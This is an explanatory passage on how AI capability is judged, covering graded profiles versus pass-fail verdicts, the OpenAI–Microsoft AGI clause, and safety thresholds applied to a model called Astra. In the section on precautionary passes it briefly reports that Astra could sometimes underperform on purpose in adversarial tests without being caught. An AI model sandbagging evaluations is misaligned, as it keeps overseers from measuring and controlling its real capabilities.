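The jump can still be real for the people who use a system. A company that needs all ten steps done correctly gets little benefit from a system that usually manages eight, and a great deal from one that almost always manages ten. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure may depend on what people want. Like partial credit, accuracy per step is useful for tracking progress, but the company needs to know the success rate for the whole task.

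### Levels, profiles and an index

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris, proposes grading AI systems by comparing their performance with people's, with separate grades for narrow and general systems.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a 1970s program that moved simulated blocks | ChatGPT |
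| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The levels show progress that a pass-or-fail verdict would hide, and they show that Deep Blue and ChatGPT are impressive in different ways. Readers can still misread them. The framework rated the best language models Competent at some narrow tasks, such as writing short essays, and placed them at the Emerging level of AGI, but Krakauer says it classed current systems as Competent narrow AI and not as any level of AGI.

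The obvious criticism is that the table has five levels of performance but only two categories of generality. A system that could do the work of a lawyer, a doctor and an accountant, but no other job, would have to count as either narrow or general. Competent AGI requires meeting the median standard on "most" cognitive tasks, so someone still has to make a pass-or-fail decision about generality, the property in dispute, by choosing which tasks to include and how many are enough.

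Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel (2025) grade generality on a five-level scale, from a system specialised in a single task to one that can handle the full range of human tasks. They rate generality separately from autonomy, the power to affect the outside world and the complexity of a system's goals. The lawyer-doctor-accountant system would fall somewhere in the middle for generality, which is a fairer description than either "narrow" or "general". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, similarly replace the question of whether a system is an "agent" with five dimensions, each with its own tests.

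Google DeepMind's newer proposal, from March 2026, would profile a system's abilities across ten cognitive faculties, according to Kahn (2026) in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* The faculties include perception, attention, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would compare the system's performance in each one with that of a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. DeepMind also offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties that existing benchmarks cover worst. The researchers expect uneven profiles, with current models far ahead of most people in mathematics and behind them in learning from experience.

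The proposal also contains a verdict, because a system must match the median adult in all ten faculties to count as AGI. This rule is quite strict, since half of all adults fall below the median in any one faculty. If people's scores in the ten faculties were unrelated, about one adult in a thousand would reach the median in all of them. If the scores followed bell curves and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, one in eleven would. Like the ten-area profile of Hendrycks and colleagues, the proposal's profile is informative whether or not anyone accepts its pass rule.

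The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, goes the other way and puts every model on a single scale. Few models have taken all the same benchmarks, so Epoch AI uses a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*. The expected score is then

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*s*(*C* − *D*))).

A computer looks for the values that best reproduce all the published scores. For example, on a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 130 should score 27%, one with 150 should score 73%, and one with 170 should score 95%. Because the benchmarks overlap, a new model can take only the hard ones and still be placed on the same scale as GPT-4. The index is therefore good for measuring the pace of progress over several years, as METR's time horizons are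 for one kind of work.

These formats all grade how well a system performs. In *Machine Psychometrics*, Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026) also want a profile of how it behaves, including whether its confidence matches its accuracy and how easily a user can talk it out of a correct answer. Both work for Evolutionairy AI, a company in this field, but their point is sound, because two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how safely someone can rely on them.

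### Faults of graded results

The numbers on a graded scale are often arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed its index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius fixed his scale with the freezing and boiling points of water. These scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as a day at 23 degrees Celsius isn't 15% hotter than one at 20. The index also has no number that marks the start of general intelligence.

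A single number can also hide changes in opposite directions. Berti and colleagues describe tasks on which models, as they get larger, first improve on the easy questions and get worse on the hard ones, and then do the reverse. The average hardly changes. Like the totals of Hendrycks and colleagues, an index can also hide a missing ability, especially because it is based on the assumption that one kind of capability lies behind every benchmark.

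Graded tests also become less informative as models approach full marks. Krakauer measures a benchmark's usefulness by how much the scores of models from the same period vary, and this variation falls towards zero near the top of the scale. He estimates that the best scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, will level off at about 94%. Near such a ceiling, a much better model may gain only a point or two. These estimates are rough, since his curve for a coding benchmark levels off at an impossible 104%.

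A set of levels is a series of pass marks. A system at the 89th percentile is Competent and one at the 90th is Expert, so each boundary has the same problem as the line between 79 and 81. Adding levels reduces the information lost. By the calculation MacCallum and colleagues use, scores that follow a bell curve, once split into two equal groups, explain 64% as much of the variation in another measurement as the full scale would. With five equal groups, the figure is about 90%.

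Some tests give graded scores only to systems that pass. Lassiter and Bent describe a common measure for programs that navigate buildings. A program that reaches its goal scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route it took, so a route twice as long as the shortest scores 0.5. A program that stops just short of the goal scores zero, the same as one that never moved.

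### One pair of systems reported both ways

Two invented systems take a test with 100 items in each of four areas. The pass mark is an average of 80.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and writing | 98 | 79 |
| Mathematics and coding | 97 | 80 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 95 | 78 |
| Remembering what it has learned | 34 | 79 |
| **Average** | **81** | **79** |
| Average a year earlier | 80 | 52 |
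| **Verdict** | **Pass** | **Fail** |

Judged by the verdict alone, A looks like a general system and B does not. But their averages differ by only two points, which could easily be luck with 400 items. The profile also shows one severe weakness in A and none in B. If the rule had required at least 70 in every area, B would have passed and A would have failed.

| Question | Where to look | Answer |
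|---|---|---|
| Who wins a bet on reaching an average of 80? | Verdict | Whoever backed A |
| Is A clearly better overall? | Averages, with their margin of error | No |
| Which system is improving faster? | Averages over time | B |
| Which one should learn a new job over several months? | Profile | Probably B |
| Does either have general intelligence? | Profile and a stated definition | It depends on whether the definition requires memory |

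The verdict answers only one of these questions, but the answer is hard to dispute. A profile gives interested parties more choice about which results to emphasize. A's developer can advertise the 98 and omit the 34, while B's developer can talk about B's progress since last year. A pass-or-fail rule that both accepted before the test removes that choice.

Publishing the scores next to the verdict keeps this advantage and takes almost no extra work. Readers who prefer a pass mark of 75, or a minimum score in each area, can then apply it themselves, which they could not do if they knew only that A had passed and B had failed.

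## Verdicts that trigger contracts and safety rules

Contracts and safety rules need a yes or a no, because a payment is either due or not, however detailed the test scores are. Splitting the decision into smaller ones helps only partly. For example, a developer can release a model to some customers before others, but each customer still either has access or does not. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

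### How the costs of error set the threshold

Suppose a developer thinks a system has a dangerous capability with probability *p*. The developer can either act as if the capability is present, for instance by delaying release to add safeguards, or carry on as normal. A "pass" here means the system has the capability, even though the developer may have hoped for a fail.

Acting when the capability is absent is a false pass, with a cost of *C*₁ in delay and lost business. Carrying on when the capability is present is a false fail, with a cost of *C*₂ in harm. The expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × *C*₁, and the expected cost of carrying on is *p* × *C*₂. Acting is cheaper when

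(1 − *p*) × *C*₁ < *p* × *C*₂, which rearranges to *p* > *C*₁ ÷ (*C*₁ + *C*₂).

If a missed danger does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should act when the probability of danger is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If a false alarm does nine times as much harm as a miss, the threshold is 90%. At a probability of 30%, the developer should therefore act in the first case and carry on in the second.

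The rule can also set a pass mark. In the earlier example, capable systems score 85 on average, incapable ones score 75, and the prior is 10%. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a system is capable reaches 10% at a score of 80 and 90% at a score of about 91. The same test therefore needs a pass mark of 80 for one decision and about 91 for the other.

In practice nobody knows *p*, *C*₁ or *C*₂ exactly. The rule also assumes only two options. If an easy precaution removes most of the danger, it makes sense to take it at a low probability and save more burdensome ones for a higher probability. The rule is still useful because it shows why "probably not" can justify relaxing about one decision but not another.

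### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a verdict that OpenAI had attained AGI could have changed its partnership with Microsoft, one of the largest in the industry. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from 2019, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI and OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. OpenAI later stated that its nonprofit board, which then had six members, would decide when the company had attained AGI. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI's explanation that such a system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". According to the Financial Times, as The Decoder reports, the clause was originally meant to keep a potentially powerful technology out of commercial use.

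This gave the decision to a party with a large stake in it. A false pass would have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's best technology and freed OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft, so the cost rule could not have given the two companies the same threshold. Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft was worried about a premature declaration.

The charter's definition of AGI, systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, was also too loose for a contract worth billions. In December 2024, The Information reported a more concrete definition from documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under that definition, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the requirement to outperform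 humans. The companies had not published the agreement, so both accounts are second-hand.

Profit is a poor measure of general intelligence, though it is easier to check. A system that did most jobs better than people might earn little if rivals sold similar systems cheaply, while a narrow program that designed drugs might earn a fortune. Judging a system's "ability to generate" profits also requires a forecast, which the two sides could dispute. The condition makes more sense as protection for investors, who would lose access to the technology only once it could repay them in full. At the time, OpenAI did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

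By 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft disagreed about how close AGI was. OODA Loop summarises a report that Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they could soon declare that they had reached AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach it. Microsoft wanted to remove the clause.

The companies compromised in October 2025. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent expert panel would have to verify it. OpenAI (2025) listed what would depend on the result:

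| Microsoft's right | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and exclusive sale of its models through Microsoft's Azure cloud | When OpenAI reached AGI |
| A share of OpenAI's revenue | When the panel verified AGI |
| Access to confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first |
| Use of OpenAI's models and products | In 2032, with or without AGI |

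The panel reduced the conflict of interest but did not settle the definition, at least in public. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted it was unclear how the panel would work or which definition it would use. The fixed dates reduced Microsoft's risk more than the panel did, because Microsoft could no longer lose the models and products through a wrong verdict.

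In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. Both had been dropped by 27 April, when Microsoft (2026) announced new terms. Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, and it says OpenAI's payments to Microsoft will continue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in force, and news outlets reached the same conclusion.

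The companies gave flexibility, certainty and greater predictability as their reasons. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, citing The Information, reports that the change was prompted by OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft was concerned might break their contract. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, says the change spares Microsoft from depending on an abstract definition that is hard to prove. This is a reasonable inference, since fixed dates are more predictable than a disputed verdict, but neither company gave it as a reason in the announcement.

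When Greg Brockman said of Astra in September that he personally thought "we're there", no payment or licence in the published terms depended on whether he was right. Under the terms of the previous October, a formal declaration saying the same thing would have sent the question to the panel, with Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at stake.

### Safety thresholds for particular capabilities

Developers' safety rules mostly avoid the word AGI. They name a dangerous capability, describe the harm it could cause, and state what the developer must do once a model has it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has a High threshold and a Critical one. These are the thresholds for cybersecurity, slightly simplified:

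| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws | Have adequate safeguards before release, and security controls during development |
| Critical | Without human help, find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them in many well-protected critical systems, or invent and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal | Have adequate safeguards during development as well, and halt development until it has specified what they are |

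A model can cross either threshold without being general. It may be able to hack into a power station even if it cannot learn a new game or remember yesterday's conversation. The verdict is also easier to check than a verdict of general intelligence, because an attack on a current web browser either works or does not. Words like "many" and "well-protected" still leave room for argument.

OpenAI sets performance thresholds for automated tests in advance, and experts may need to examine a model more closely if it reaches one. The final decision is a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI also treats any single round of test results as a lower bound on the model's capability, since better elicitation might reveal more.

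### "Cannot rule out" as a precautionary pass

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. Although the evidence was preliminary, OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and set up monitoring that could interrupt risky actions.

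Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI suspected contamination. It built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Google's browser that runs website code. Astra did well on these too, and while doing so found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it produced an attack that took over a computer when the browser opened a web page, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-protected operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

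For the 25 days between the two announcements, OpenAI treated Astra with extra caution without claiming that it had the capability. This is a *precautionary pass*. It requires only that nobody has shown the capability to be absent, while an ordinary pass requires evidence that it is present. This can be sensible under the cost rule. If the threshold for acting is 10%, a developer that puts the probability at 20% should act, even though the model probably lacks the capability.

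Anthropic had used the same reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It considered two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The lower one is significant help to people with a basic technical education, and the higher one is substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold, so it applied the stricter protections without deciding whether they were necessary. It did rule out the higher threshold. A single verdict of "dangerous" or "safe" would have hidden the fact that Anthropic treated the model as reaching the lower threshold, as a precaution, but not the higher one.

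Ruling a capability out is likely to get harder. Business Standard reports that in adversarial tests, Astra could sometimes underperform on purpose without being caught. OpenAI's framework allows for this by permitting a conservative upper estimate of what the model could do at full effort. Google DeepMind (2025) applies some safeguards before a model reaches a threshold, so it depends less on knowing exactly when the model crosses it.

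### Criticisms of precautionary passes and self-assessment

"Cannot rule out" could mean a probability of 5% or 60%, and OpenAI gave no figure for Astra. The phrase will also become less informative if developers use it for every new model. For Astra, the phrase worked fairly well because OpenAI kept testing and replaced it with a definite verdict within a month.

Precautions also have drawbacks, including for users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may misclassify legitimate activity as misuse and slow or stop it, even when the work is unrelated to cybersecurity.

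The thresholds are open to dispute. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and says the Critical one sounds extremely high. It also objects to the emphasis on automation, because a model could greatly increase what human attackers can do before it can replace them. This is a good objection, since a person's involvement in an attack doesn't reduce the harm to the victim.

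According to the same post, it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough for the safeguards against misuse. For example, on OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI judged its safeguards, which also include monitoring and limited access, sufficient for release. But its announcement gave no minimum acceptable refusal rate, so outsiders could not tell whether the improved rate was a pass.

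It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its own rule on development. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August it paused some work on Astra and continued the rest under stricter controls. That would comply if OpenAI had already specified those safeguards, but it did not say in its August announcement whether it had.

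The most serious objection is that developers judge themselves. At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. Outside experts may test a model, but under its framework OpenAI commits to this only when it thinks deeper testing is warranted and outside testing is "available and feasible".

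The cost rule shows why this matters even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose a false alarm would cost a developer 100 and a missed danger would cost the world 900, so the right threshold is 10%. If the developer would bear only 90 of the 900 and considered only its own costs, it would set the threshold at 100/(100 + 90), or 53%, and ignore dangers that were quite likely to be real.

Competition adds to the pressure. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework does allow OpenAI to relax its safeguards in that situation, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, the company announces the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. OpenAI itself would decide whether the risk had meaningfully increased and whether its safeguards were still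 more protective.

OpenAI's handling of Astra is some evidence on the other side. The company reached a verdict that delayed its own product and invited scrutiny, when it could presumably have avoided that verdict by demanding more proof. But outsiders learn when a developer announces a concern, and they have no comparable record of the cases in which it decided there was nothing to announce.

### OpenAI's proposal of November 2026

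OpenAI has since proposed limits on general capability that would apply to every leading developer. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman argue for evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman favour measuring progress with *perplexity*, which they call "our closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations.

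Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, much like the pre-training loss that Du and colleagues used. OpenAI reports its logarithm, and a lower figure means better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives figures for OpenAI's own code:

| Log-perplexity | Model or capability |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
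| About 0.91 | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | A later model that produced major results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | Not reached; Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities |

If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token rose from about 37% at 0.99 to about 47% at 0.76.

Pachocki argues that new capabilities appear as perplexity falls, but nobody can predict which ones. Safety thresholds like those for cyberattacks work only for dangers that somebody has thought of and tested for. A limit on perplexity could stop development before an unforeseen capability appeared. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it, such as a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning.

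Perplexity has serious gaps as a measure, several of which he lists himself. It leaves out improvements made after the initial training, including step-by-step reasoning. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar figures, although they are almost three years apart. Under a limit based on perplexity alone, they would have received much the same verdict despite the large difference in what they could do. Equal steps on the scale may also represent unequal gains in ability, because no model can predict text perfectly and small improvements matter more near the unknown minimum.

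Developers also test on different texts and split them into tokens differently. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief thinks the companies' scores can't yet be compared directly. A common limit would require every company to test on the same text, and someone would have to keep that text out of all their training data.

The case for a shared limit is stronger than the case for this particular measure. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". If every developer had to stop at the same point, a false alarm would set each one back less against its rivals. In the example above, halving the loss from a false alarm from 100 to 50 would lower the threshold for acting from 10% to about 5%, which would justify more caution.

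The proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if one did not (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot (post reproduced in NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). Until developers settle those details, the proposal cannot produce a verdict on any model.
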